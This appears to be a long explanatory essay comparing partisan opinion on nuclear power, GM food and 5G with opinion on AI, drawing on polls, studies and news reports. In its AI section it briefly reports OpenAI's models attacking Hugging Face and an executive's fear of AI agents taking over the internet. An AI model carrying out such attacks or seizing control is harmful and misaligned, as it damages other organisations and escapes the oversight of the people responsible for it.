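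The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it didn't reassure people about having a reactor nearby. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) drew on about 230 surveys and found that acceptance of a local plant had declined steadily since the early 1970s. In an October 1978 Harris poll, 56% opposed a plant in their community and 35% favored one. Support for building more plants somewhere in the country held up until the Three Mile Island accident.

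### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the accident, supporters of new nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points in Harris polls. The lead fell to 1 point shortly afterwards, then recovered to 19 by August. Opponents briefly moved ahead in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters led again by 12 points. A review of more than forty polls, published in the magazine Resources, gives these figures and suggests two reasons why the lasting effect was fairly mild. Opinion had already started to turn before the accident, and people could see the accident as evidence for or against nuclear power, since a reactor had failed but nobody had been hurt.

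The polls show plenty of distrust. Consistent majorities accused the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, of hiding the danger, and 44% rated the new regulator positively while 41% rated it negatively. Yet the share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points between October 1978 and April 1979. Many people apparently thought the company had lied but still believed that someone could run a reactor safely.

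The accident divided men and women much more clearly than it divided the parties. Men's support returned almost to its earlier level within two years, while women's did not. Rankin and colleagues broke opinion down by sex, education, income, occupation, age and region, but had no section on party. *Nuclear reactions*, an article from the same decade, found that most demographic factors other than gender had only a modest influence. Researchers may have paid little attention to party differences that did exist, but these don't seem to have been the main division.

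Researchers disagree about how much the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, changed American opinion of nuclear power. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, argues that it turned ambivalence into lasting majority opposition, and cites a 1999 poll in which 60% opposed building more plants and 26% favored it. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* says that support dipped only slightly and was higher by the autumn. Bisconti has long polled for the nuclear industry, but the two accounts may also rest on different questions, since someone can accept existing reactors and oppose new ones. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports that support for using nuclear energy was 57% in a 1994 Gallup poll and 45% in a 1999 Associated Press poll, both far higher than the 26% Rosa cites for building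 more plants.

Nuclear policy diverged from public opinion. In 1980, voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected anti-nuclear measures, while Oregon's voters halted new plants until the federal government had a place to put the waste. But no company ordered a new American reactor for decades after 1978, and high costs and slower growth in electricity demand mattered at least as much as public opinion. Plants already under construction kept opening through the 1980s, and the number of reactors peaked at 111 in 1990, when opposition was supposedly strongest.

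### How opposition came to lean left

Environmental groups led the fight against nuclear power and increasingly allied with Democrats. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat who had trained in nuclear engineering, campaigned on using nuclear power only as a last resort. The 1980 Democratic platform promised to retire nuclear plants as other fuels became available, while Ronald Reagan wanted to build more. After that, each party had a position on reactors, and voters who cared about the environment had a different party to support from those who wanted cheap energy.

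Republicans and Democrats were clearly divided over nuclear energy by the time Gallup was asking about it regularly. Most Republicans have favored it in Gallup's polls since 2001. Democrats' support has risen above 50% only four times since 1994 and has never passed 54%, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

Distrust helped create the opposition to nuclear power but probably doesn't explain why it leaned left. Rosa attributes the opposition to the industry's false assurances about safety, cost and waste, and to growing mistrust of institutions such as the Department of Energy. But majorities large enough to include many Republicans thought Metropolitan Edison had hidden the danger. Rankin and colleagues found that worry about reactor accidents best predicted whether people would accept a plant within five miles, closely followed by the belief that the country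 needed nuclear power to free itself from Arab oil. Views on government regulation also mattered. People with the same doubts about a utility could still disagree about whether the energy was worth the risk, and the parties already had similar disagreements over coal and oil.

The opposition also wasn't a revolt against experts whom one party had come to distrust. Cohen and Lichter report in *Nuclear Power* that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy while public opposition grew. They attribute much of the shift to activists and the media.

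### More support, but still a gap

Support for nuclear power has grown in both parties since 2020. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who favored more plants rose from 43% that year to 59% in the spring of 2025. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power expansion sees bipartisan support in Pew survey* (2025), this was the first time both parties were favorable. The first row of the table uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), and the second row uses figures from its *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

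| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor more nuclear plants, 2020 → 2025 | 37% → 52% | 53% → 69% | 16 → 17 points |
| The government should encourage nuclear power, 2022 → 2026 | 32% → 38% | 42% → 54% | 10 → 16 points |

The gap between the parties didn't shrink in either series. It grew in Gallup's polls on whether people favor using nuclear energy, because Republicans' support rose by 12 points between 2023 and 2025, to 74%, while Democrats' was still only 46%. The gap did narrow on another Gallup question. The share of Democrats who wanted "more emphasis" on nuclear power rose by 10 points between 2021 and 2026, to 42%, while the share of Republicans edged up to 52%, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

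How nuclear power compares with other energy sources has changed more clearly. That 10-point party gap was the smallest of the six sources Gallup asked about, and the gap on wind was 59 points. Nuclear power now looks like common ground partly because Republicans have turned sharply against wind and solar power since 2020. In Pew's 2025 survey, sex still mattered more than party, with 74% of men and 44% of women in favor of more nuclear plants.

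Bisconti Research (2026) calls polarized opinion on nuclear energy a myth, because most people only somewhat favor or somewhat oppose it. The parties can still differ, since people can divide by party without holding extreme views. But people feel more strongly about a plant nearby. In Gallup's 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, 34% strongly opposed a nuclear plant in their area and 18% strongly favored one.

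### Why Democrats softened

Climate change gave Democrats a reason to reconsider nuclear power. In Pew's 2025 survey, 40% of people who favored more plants said the main reason was that nuclear power is clean or low in carbon, while 44% of opponents mentioned safety. Environmentalism, once a reason to oppose reactors, is now also a reason to support them.

The climate argument for nuclear power took a long time to persuade people. When pollsters presented nuclear power in 1999 as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change, 55% still opposed it and 42% favored it. Since then, Americans have had two more decades without a serious accident at home, and Democrats have come to worry more about the climate. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, but a majority of Democrats still favored nuclear energy in Gallup's poll a year later.

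Energy prices are a less convincing explanation. Gallup links the growth in support to inflation and notes that a majority opposed nuclear energy in 2016, when gas was cheap. But the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the cost and supply of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear energy kept rising. Electricity demand has probably influenced politicians and companies more than voters. The Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) reports that technology companies want nuclear power for their data centers, and that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, discussed new reactors with Trump, who backed the idea.

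Voters haven't simply followed their party leaders on nuclear power. The Democratic platform endorsed it in 2020 for the first time since 1972, and in March 2023 the Biden administration committed more than $1 billion to keeping plants open. Gallup noted the next month that leaders of both parties favored nuclear energy but the public still split sharply by party. Agreement among leaders may have helped raise support among Democrats, but it hasn't undone a division that leaders, activists and voters had built up since the 1970s.

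The party divide over nuclear power has nearly disappeared in Congress. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which cut licensing fees for advanced reactors and aimed to speed up their approval, passed the House by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. The two senators opposed were Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Ed Markey, a Democrat. In 2025, Trump issued four executive orders to expand nuclear power, and the tax law he signed that July kept many of the incentives for it. The states have been more divided. Salon (2023) reported that Republican-controlled states had adopted more pro-nuclear policies, although Democratic-controlled California reversed its decision to close its last nuclear plant.

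Legislators could agree because few voters feel strongly enough about reactors in general to vote against them over the issue. But in Gallup's 2026 poll, 59% of Republicans favored a nuclear plant in their area and 59% of Democrats opposed one, so companies may run into a party divide when they look for sites, even under a law that almost no one in Congress opposed.

The ADVANCE Act also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has criticised the industry since the 1970s, objected that the law would weaken safety oversight. The commission now has to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as the dangers, though it still doesn't promote it as its predecessor did. After a serious accident, people would ask whether the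 new mission had made the commission careless, and both parties would have to answer for the change.

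## Why did genetically modified food and 5G not become party issues?

Genetically modified (GM) food and 5G attracted many of the same suspicions as vaccines and nuclear power, above all that companies were hiding a danger with officials' help. GM food contains ingredients from plants whose genes scientists have altered, for example so that a crop can survive a weedkiller. 5G is the fifth generation of mobile phone networks, which companies began launching in 2019. Neither seems to have divided Democrats from Republicans much, even though a majority of Americans have said in some polls that GM food is unsafe.

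### Party gaps on food

There is good evidence that Americans' views on GM food did not split by party. In 2014, 57% of Americans said it was generally unsafe to eat and 37% said it was safe, and Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* found no significant difference by party or ideology. In May and June 2016, Pew asked 1,480 adults whether GM food was worse for people's health than other food, and Republicans and Democrats again gave almost the same answers (*The New Food Fights*). A survey of that size could miss a real gap of about 6 points between the parties, but not one of 20.

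| Answer | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is worse for health than other food | 2016 | 40% | 39% | 1 point |
| I care a great deal about GM food | 2016 | 16% | 16% | 0 points |
| Organic food has health benefits | 2016 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe | 2014 | 23% | 39% | −16 points |

The General Social Survey, a long-running national study, also found almost no difference by ideology. According to Discover's *Do liberals oppose genetically modified organisms more than conservatives?*, 30% of liberals, 30% of moderates and 31% of conservatives said they would not eat GM food.

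Food issues can divide the parties, and pesticides are an example. Americans have argued about regulating pesticides since the 1960s, and Democrats already had a reputation for wanting stricter environmental rules.

Pew's 2014 survey did find one large political difference on GM food. People who didn't lean toward either party were 21 points less likely than Democrats to call it safe, after Pew accounted for factors such as sex, race, education and knowledge of science. We would expect roughly this result if worry followed anti-establishment orientation. But the survey didn't measure that orientation, and many people without a party simply pay little attention to politics.

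Pollsters have asked about 5G much less often, so the case that it isn't a party issue rests mostly on how politicians have behaved.

A party gap on GM food could have opened since 2016. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, leads a movement called Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), which campaigns against food additives, pesticides and some vaccines. In April 2026, KFF found that 41% of adults supported MAHA, and two-thirds of them were Republicans or leaned Republican. Reason's *Trump Won With the MAHA Vote. Now He Might Be Losing It* (2026) reports that 49% of people in the movement saw a ban on GM food as a core issue. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Politico Poll Shows Make America Healthy Again Movement (MAHA) Drawing Public Support* reports that 56% of Americans overall supported a ban in a Politico poll. Neither figure on a ban compares Democrats with Republicans.

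### What opponents of GM food believe

Scientists and the public disagree about GM food far more than Republicans and Democrats do. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Many people didn't know what scientists thought. In 2016, 14% of Americans believed that almost all scientists agreed GM food was safe, and 53% believed that half or fewer did.

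Much of the opposition to GM food was weak. In the 2016 survey, which let people say they were unsure about its effect on health, 26% did. When asked which way they leaned, most of them said it was neither better nor worse than other food. The 2014 question offered only "safe" and "unsafe", which probably made opposition look more settled than it was. But the share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health also grew, from 39% in 2016 to 51% in October 2019, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020).

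The people most worried about GM food distrusted companies much more than they distrusted scientists. In 2016, 21% of people who cared a great deal about GM food trusted food industry leaders at least somewhat to give full and accurate information about its health effects, compared with 48% of those who cared little. The two groups trusted scientists about equally. The worried group's main complaint about research was that industry influenced it. Half of them thought scientists' desire to help their industries affected the findings most of the time.

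Distrust of companies and regulators doesn't produce a party gap if both parties share it. In KFF's 2026 poll, only 25% of adults, and fewer than half of each party, trusted food and beverage companies to act in the public's interest. 36% of adults were confident that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food, could act without outside interference, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed.

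Some psychologists think opposition to genetically modified (GM) food depends more on moral conviction than on estimates of risk. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and income, and found that 64% opposed GM food. Most of these opponents, 45% of the whole sample, were "absolutely" opposed, meaning they wanted to prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. Absolute opponents were more easily disgusted in general, and the thought of eating GM food disgusted them more than it did other people. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, a later study of 1,599 people by the same researchers, found that most opponents in the United States, France and Germany were also absolutely opposed.

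*No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply to the first study, reanalysed that study's data and found that absolute opponents' moral judgments depended mainly on how harmful they thought GM food was. Perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in those judgments as disgust. Someone who says that no benefit could justify GM food might say so because she is convinced it will make people ill, and she might change her mind if she stopped believing that.

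People could also oppose GM food absolutely without caring much about it. Only 16% of Americans told Pew that they cared a great deal about the issue. Absolute opponents made up 45% of the other survey's respondents, so if both surveys describe the same public, at least 29% of Americans were absolutely opposed but did not care a great deal.

Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked more than 2,000 American and European adults how well they understood GM food, then tested their knowledge of science, including genetics. The most extreme opponents rated their understanding highest and scored lowest. The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, where they suspect people's views depend more on which political group they belong to than on what they know. If so, the result for GM food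 is further evidence that opinion on it didn't depend on party.

However, the test covered scientific facts, not how companies or regulators behave, so a person can know little about DNA and still have good reasons to distrust a seed company.

### Europe blocked the crops, America grew them

American regulators let GM crops spread with few special rules. In 1992 the FDA decided to treat most food from GM plants like any other food, and farmers began planting the crops widely in the mid-1990s. By 2016, more than 90% of American soybeans, corn, cotton and canola came from GM seeds, according to Pew.

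Genetically modified crops were already in most processed food, so American opponents campaigned for labels. Voters in California, Washington, Colorado and Oregon rejected labelling measures between 2012 and 2014, after food and seed companies far outspent supporters. The Oregon measure lost by fewer than 1,000 votes. Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law, which took effect on 1 July 2016.

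Congress overrode Vermont's labelling law within weeks. Pat Roberts, a Republican senator from Kansas, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democratic senator from Michigan, negotiated a national disclosure law that preempted state labelling rules, and Barack Obama signed it that July. Companies had to disclose GM ingredients from 2022, but they could use a symbol, or a code that shoppers scan with a phone, instead of words on the package. Many food companies preferred this to a different rule in every state. Opponents of GM food won a label, but a weaker one than Vermont's, and the law did not restrict the crops.

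In Europe, GM food arrived just after officials had lost much of the public's trust over beef. British ministers had said for years that beef was safe to eat despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in the country's cattle. In March 1996 they admitted that BSE had probably given people a fatal brain disease. That autumn, shipments of American GM soybeans, mixed with ordinary ones, reached European ports. BSE was unrelated to genetic modification, but the same kind of official was now saying the soybeans were safe.

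Supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients, and from 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops. Five governments said in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. This de facto moratorium lasted until 2004, by which time the EU had adopted the stricter rules. In 2015 the EU also let member states ban crops it had approved, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory.

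Opposition in Europe also came from both left and right. Conservative-led governments banned cultivation of a GM maize in France in 2008 and in Germany in 2009.

Americans also had many doubts about GM food, so public opinion can't fully explain why European and American rules differed so much. BSE had given Europeans a recent and frightening reason to distrust food regulators. The approval process mattered at least as much. The EU needed votes from national governments to approve a crop, so a few reluctant governments could delay approval. In the United States, crops could go ahead unless opponents persuaded Congress or a federal agency to stop them. Opponents without a major party behind them could therefore obstruct GM crops much more easily in Europe than in the United States.

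On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a law that relaxes the EU's rules for some gene-edited crops. New genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can make small, precise changes to a plant's DNA. The law splits the resulting plants into two categories, according to the Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will face roughly the same rules as ordinary plants. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the older GM rules. That process can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026), an industry press release.

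The law keeps some of the old restrictions. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticides can't qualify for the more lightly regulated category. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* notes that member states can still ban cultivation of the more heavily modified plants and that organic farmers may not use either kind. The rules will apply two years after the law enters into force.

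### The campaign against 5G

People worried about radiation from power lines and mobile phones long before 5G. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves that phones use as "possibly carcinogenic", a category for substances and exposures with limited evidence that they cause cancer. 5G then required many new antennas, some on lampposts outside people's homes.

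Early in 2020, people online began to claim that 5G caused Covid-19 or weakened the body's defences against it. They pointed out that Wuhan, where the first known outbreak occurred, had recently opened a 5G network. Many cities with no outbreak had also recently opened one, and the virus soon spread quickly in Iran, which had hardly any 5G.

In April 2020, arsonists attacked dozens of British phone masts, including some that didn't carry 5G and one that served a temporary Covid hospital in Birmingham. Telecoms engineers reported harassment, violence and murder threats, according to Northumbria University's *Belief in 5G COVID-19 conspiracy theories linked to violence, reveals Northumbria study*.

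Jolley and Paterson (2020), in *Pylons ablaze*, surveyed 601 Britons to find out how belief in a link between 5G and Covid-19 might lead to violence. People who believed in the link more strongly tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more likely to think violence was a justified response to it. The belief may cause anger, which then makes violence seem acceptable. But the researchers measured everything in one survey, so they couldn't tell which came first, and people who are already angry may be drawn to theories that give them someone to blame.

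Very few people who believed the 5G conspiracy theory attacked anything. CREST, a British security research centre, surveyed 800 people in September 2022 and found that, on average, almost 10% agreed with a set of conspiracy theories about Covid-19. The share who believed the 5G theory may have been higher or lower, but a tenth of British adults is about five million people, and there were only dozens of arson attacks.

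The attacks didn't stop the new networks. That July, Britain ordered phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, but it did so for national security reasons. Intelligence officials and both main parties shared that concern, but they didn't support the health campaign.

American opponents of 5G also faced a legal obstacle. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars state and local governments from refusing an antenna because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. Courts have read "environmental effects" to include effects on health. Residents who fear radiation therefore have to object on other grounds, such as a mast's appearance, and a council that openly cites their fear when it refuses an antenna will probably lose in court. Congress passed the law by 414 votes to 16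 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate, more than two decades before 5G.

That left the federal limits as the main target. In 2021 a court told the Federal Communications Commission to explain properly why it had not updated its limits since 1996. Kennedy's organisation, Children's Health Defense, was among the groups that sued. The ruling didn't strike down the limits or stop companies from building 5G networks.

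Local fears had more effect where local authorities could act on them. Brussels halted a 5G trial in 2019 because the network could not meet the region's strict radiation limits.

### Did the parties fail to take sides?

Voters had no clear party position to copy on either technology. Under Obama, the Federal Communications Commission opened radio frequencies for 5G in 2016, and Donald Trump said in 2019 that America had to win the race to build it. Critics weren't all on one side either. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was still a Democrat when he began campaigning against 5G, and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal complained in 2019 about the lack of research into its safety. On GM food, a Republican and a Democrat wrote the disclosure law together.

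Parties may have taken no position partly because their own voters were divided. If about 40% of each party's voters think GM food is unhealthy, a candidate who takes a firm position on it will annoy many of their own supporters.

The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement offers a test, because it put a critic of food companies into a Republican government. Opinions of the movement soon followed party. Views of MAHA grew more negative between May and August 2025, particularly among Democrats, according to farmdoc daily (2025), a University of Illinois publication. Support for MAHA was never mainly a matter of general distrust. *Food System Beliefs of Make America Healthy Again Supporters* (Kalaitzandonakes, Ellison and Coppess, 2025) found that Trump voters had about 4.5 times the odds of supporting MAHA as people who hadn't voted for him, after accounting for ideology and other traits.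 Supporters also trusted food manufacturers and the government more than other people did, though some of their trust in the government was probably trust in Trump.

Yet MAHA's main food policies remain popular in both parties. In KFF's 2026 poll, 75% of adults said there was too little regulation of chemical additives in food and 64% said the same of pesticides, including majorities in each party. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Split on How Safe our Food Is*, 78% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats wanted to ban long-lasting pollutants known as "forever chemicals" from drinking water. The agreement predates the movement. Purdue University's *Americans on both sides come together over food policy* (2020) describes surveys in which Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on several food policies between 2011 and 2018.

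Vaccines divide the parties much more than food dyes do, even though Kennedy leads on both issues. In a March 2026 Politico poll, 58% of 2024 Trump voters and 29% of Kamala Harris voters supported limiting vaccines (The Daily Beast, *Scathing Poll Reveals Trump Has a Major MAHA Problem*). A likely reason is that Democratic politicians defend vaccines but have little interest in defending food dyes, so voters hear the parties disagree only about vaccines. The comparison isn't a clean test of this explanation, because the parties had divided over vaccines before Kennedy took office.

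### Did voters just not care?

Low public interest is a weak explanation for the lack of a party gap on GM food. Politicians did have little reason to campaign on it, since only 6% of Americans followed news about it very closely in 2016. But Democrats and Republicans were 16 points apart on pesticides in 2014, and there is no sign that most people thought much about pesticides either.

In KFF's poll, about four in ten registered voters said food policy would have a major impact on their vote in 2026, and about the same share said so of vaccine policy. Both were well behind health costs. If importance decided which issues divide the parties, food and vaccines should divide them about equally. But the poll asked about food policy in general, which interests far more people than GM crops do, so low importance could still be part of the reason GM food didn't become a party issue. Low importance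 better explains why American opponents of GM food won so little, since members of Congress had little to fear from ignoring them.

### Who gains and who pays?

The benefits and drawbacks of 5G don't fall mainly on either party's supporters. Almost everyone uses a mobile phone, and companies put masts in both Democratic cities and Republican suburbs.

GM crops are harder to explain this way. Republicans didn't defend them more than Democrats did, even though farmers and seed companies gain the most from them and farmers lean Republican. This is probably because most Republicans aren't farmers and would pay the same higher food prices as Democrats if the government restricted GM ingredients. Prices do affect opinion. When KFF told people that stricter rules on additives could make food more expensive, the share who thought there was too little regulation fell from 75% to 62%.

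The costs of restrictions have become a bigger problem within the Republican Party since MAHA joined it. In the survey by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, people with a close relative who farmed had roughly half the odds of supporting MAHA, compared with people who had the same politics and other traits but no such relative. In February 2026, Trump sided with farmers and angered MAHA activists by ordering protection for domestic production of a widely used weedkiller, according to Reuters' *Affordability beats other top issues for MAHA voters, poll finds* (2026). Many GM crops are designed to survive being sprayed with weedkiller, so a Republican leader would upset farmers by attacking those crops and MAHA activists by defending them.

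## Which of these four technologies does AI resemble?

AI most resembles nuclear power, but it differs from all four technologies in that some of the people who make it say it could kill everyone. Vaccine makers, reactor builders, seed companies and phone companies all said their products were safe, so people who distrusted them had a reason to be afraid.

| | Vaccines | Nuclear power | GM food | 5G | AI |
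|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do official experts say about the danger? | Very small, though the health secretary is a sceptic | Small, with strict rules | No greater than for other food | None shown within radiation limits | They disagree, and many warn of catastrophe |
| Do the makers warn of catastrophe? | No | No, apart from a few engineers | No | No | Several company leaders do |
| Who gains and who pays? | Nearly everyone gains, and a few people have side effects | Electricity users gain, and neighbors bear the risk | Farmers and seed companies gain most | Phone users gain, and some people dislike the masts | Companies and users gain, and workers and data center neighbors fear the costs |
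| Can people opt out? | Usually, at some cost | Not if they live near a plant | Largely, by buying organic food | Not from the masts | Only from using it themselves |
| How visible is the harm? | Side effects are rare, and so are the diseases while vaccination is high | Accidents are rare but famous | No proven harm | No proven harm | Cyberattacks make the news, but the worst predictions are about the future |
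| Do the parties oppose each other? | Strongly, on mandates | Voters do, but Congress mostly doesn't | Not in 2016 | No sign of it | Increasingly on speed, much less on safety |

### What AI experts and companies say

AI experts have generally been less worried than the public. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 400 registered US voters and 120 AI researchers on 18 large-scale risks, from lost privacy to the collapse of civilization. The voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and were more in favor of slowing AI down. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much worse if they happened.

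The 120 researchers may not be typical, because the team had emailed 8,000 people who had published machine-learning papers to find them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also couldn't say whether the voters or the researchers were closer to the truth. Voters may have been alarmist, or researchers may have had reasons to play down dangers they were helping to create.

Pew found a similar divide in a paired study of experts and the public published in 2025. According to the essay *Artificial Debates*, 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI, and 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expected it to benefit them personally.

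Scientists were calmer than the public about GM food too. But hardly any leading plant scientists expected a catastrophe, whereas some of the most senior people in AI take the possibility seriously. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories weren't a random sample of their colleagues, and someone can support building these tools without expecting a catastrophe.

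In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. He worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. The closest nuclear precedent is probably from 1976, when three engineers resigned from General Electric to campaign against reactors, though the company itself kept defending its reactors.

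Reassurance about AI comes mainly from Donald Trump and from Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that AI runs on. Huang has called the risks overblown.

### Costs, choice and visible harm

Futurism cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which about 64% of Americans thought the general population was unlikely to share in AI's economic benefits. Voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more were among the groups that liked AI in an April poll by Fox News (2026), with 54% viewing it favorably.

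The harm people fear most directly is losing work. In a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it includes jobs lost to AI. The word "AI" may itself have alarmed people, though the 4-point difference could also be chance.

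AI is more like a nuclear reactor than a vaccine or genetically modified food, because people can't avoid its effects just by refusing to use it. Someone who never uses a chatbot may still have an employer who decides to automate, live next door to a data center or be the victim of an AI-run cyberattack.

Some harm is already visible. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. But the attack hurt few members of the public, and much of the worry is about things that haven't happened yet. A Minnesota truck driver, for example, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

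People who voted for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump differ more over what to do about AI than over how dangerous it is. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The gap was wider on pausing development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% of Americans were "almost certain" AI could wipe everyone out, with an even split between Harris and Trump voters.

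### "They are building something dangerous"

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both treat distrust of AI companies as a reason to worry more. The companies' leaders say AI might kill vast numbers of people, yet they keep building it. Even a well-intentioned executive would find it hard to stop, because competitors would carry on and take the customers. The industry also spends heavily on elections. Curi reports that Sanders, at the Pro-Human Assembly, challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who want strict rules.

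People can believe these warnings without thinking executives are honest. A company that lies for profit would normally say its product is safe. Warning that the product is dangerous invites regulation and can frighten investors, and stocks did slip on the Monday after Amodei published his essay. An Anthropic researcher resigned that month to accuse the company of "gambling with our lives".

Trump accidentally made a similar point by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to criticize AI leaders' business sense, but one obvious explanation for their calls is that they are frightened.

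Some ordinary people in both parties also share the suspicion. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, a 75-year-old Democrat expected companies to take shortcuts on safety because "profit is their bottom line". A 41-year-old Republican said companies build things because they can, without asking whether they should.

### "They exaggerate to sell it"

David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who advises Trump on AI, thinks people should distrust the warnings about it. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he blames them on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm in September was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt).

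The point about open-source AI is the strongest part of this case. A large company can afford safety tests and lawyers, but a small competitor may not be able to, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Strict rules could therefore protect the companies that ask for them. Warnings may also help companies raise money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that making AI sound immensely powerful reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely.

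A sceptic can add that people who really expected AI to cause extinction would stop working on it. The AI companies reply that others would build it anyway, but this is also convenient for them to believe.

This argument is stronger against companies than against individuals. A researcher who resigns gains nothing from rules that protect his former employer. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" worked for companies that compete fiercely, so their joint support could fit a plan by large companies to shut out small ones, but not a plan by one company to beat the others. Executives can also both believe a warning and profit from it. Amodei himself thinks some warnings were excessive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he complained that "some of the least sensible voices" had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, and wrote that this was bound to cause a backlash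 and leave the issue polarized.

People who distrust everyone's motives should also distrust reassurances about AI from Nvidia and Trump. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and Trump wants credit for the boom.

### Do people believe the warnings?

In the Politico poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least roughly 13% saw that risk but didn't say the leaders were sincere.

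Most people who distrust AI's leaders are also worried about AI. A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% of Americans must have been in both groups (74 + 73 − 100), or about 64% of the distrustful. We can't tell from these totals whether distrustful people were more worried than everyone else, but most of them can't have dismissed the danger as sales talk.

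Voters already distrusted the industry in August 2023, when 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to a poll cited by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules. People can believe a warning without wanting the person who gives it to be in charge. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads resonated with many respondents, but most didn't trust him to manage the risk. Blue Rose Research found that voters were also suspicious of leaders who promised that AI would benefit everyone.

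So far, distrust seems to raise worry more than it lowers it. In the seven-country survey of December 2025, people with less confidence in technology companies saw more risk in AI. But the survey came before the companies' warnings became so prominent and Trump called the danger a hoax. Basu says Trump casts AI's critics as an elite "expert" class telling him no, which gives anti-establishment Republicans a reason to dismiss the danger. If many of them accept that portrayal, distrust of elites could make people on the left more worried and people on the right less worried. The two effects would partly cancel out in a national poll, so researchers would need to measure the link between distrust and worry separately in each party.

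### What daily use and accidents might change

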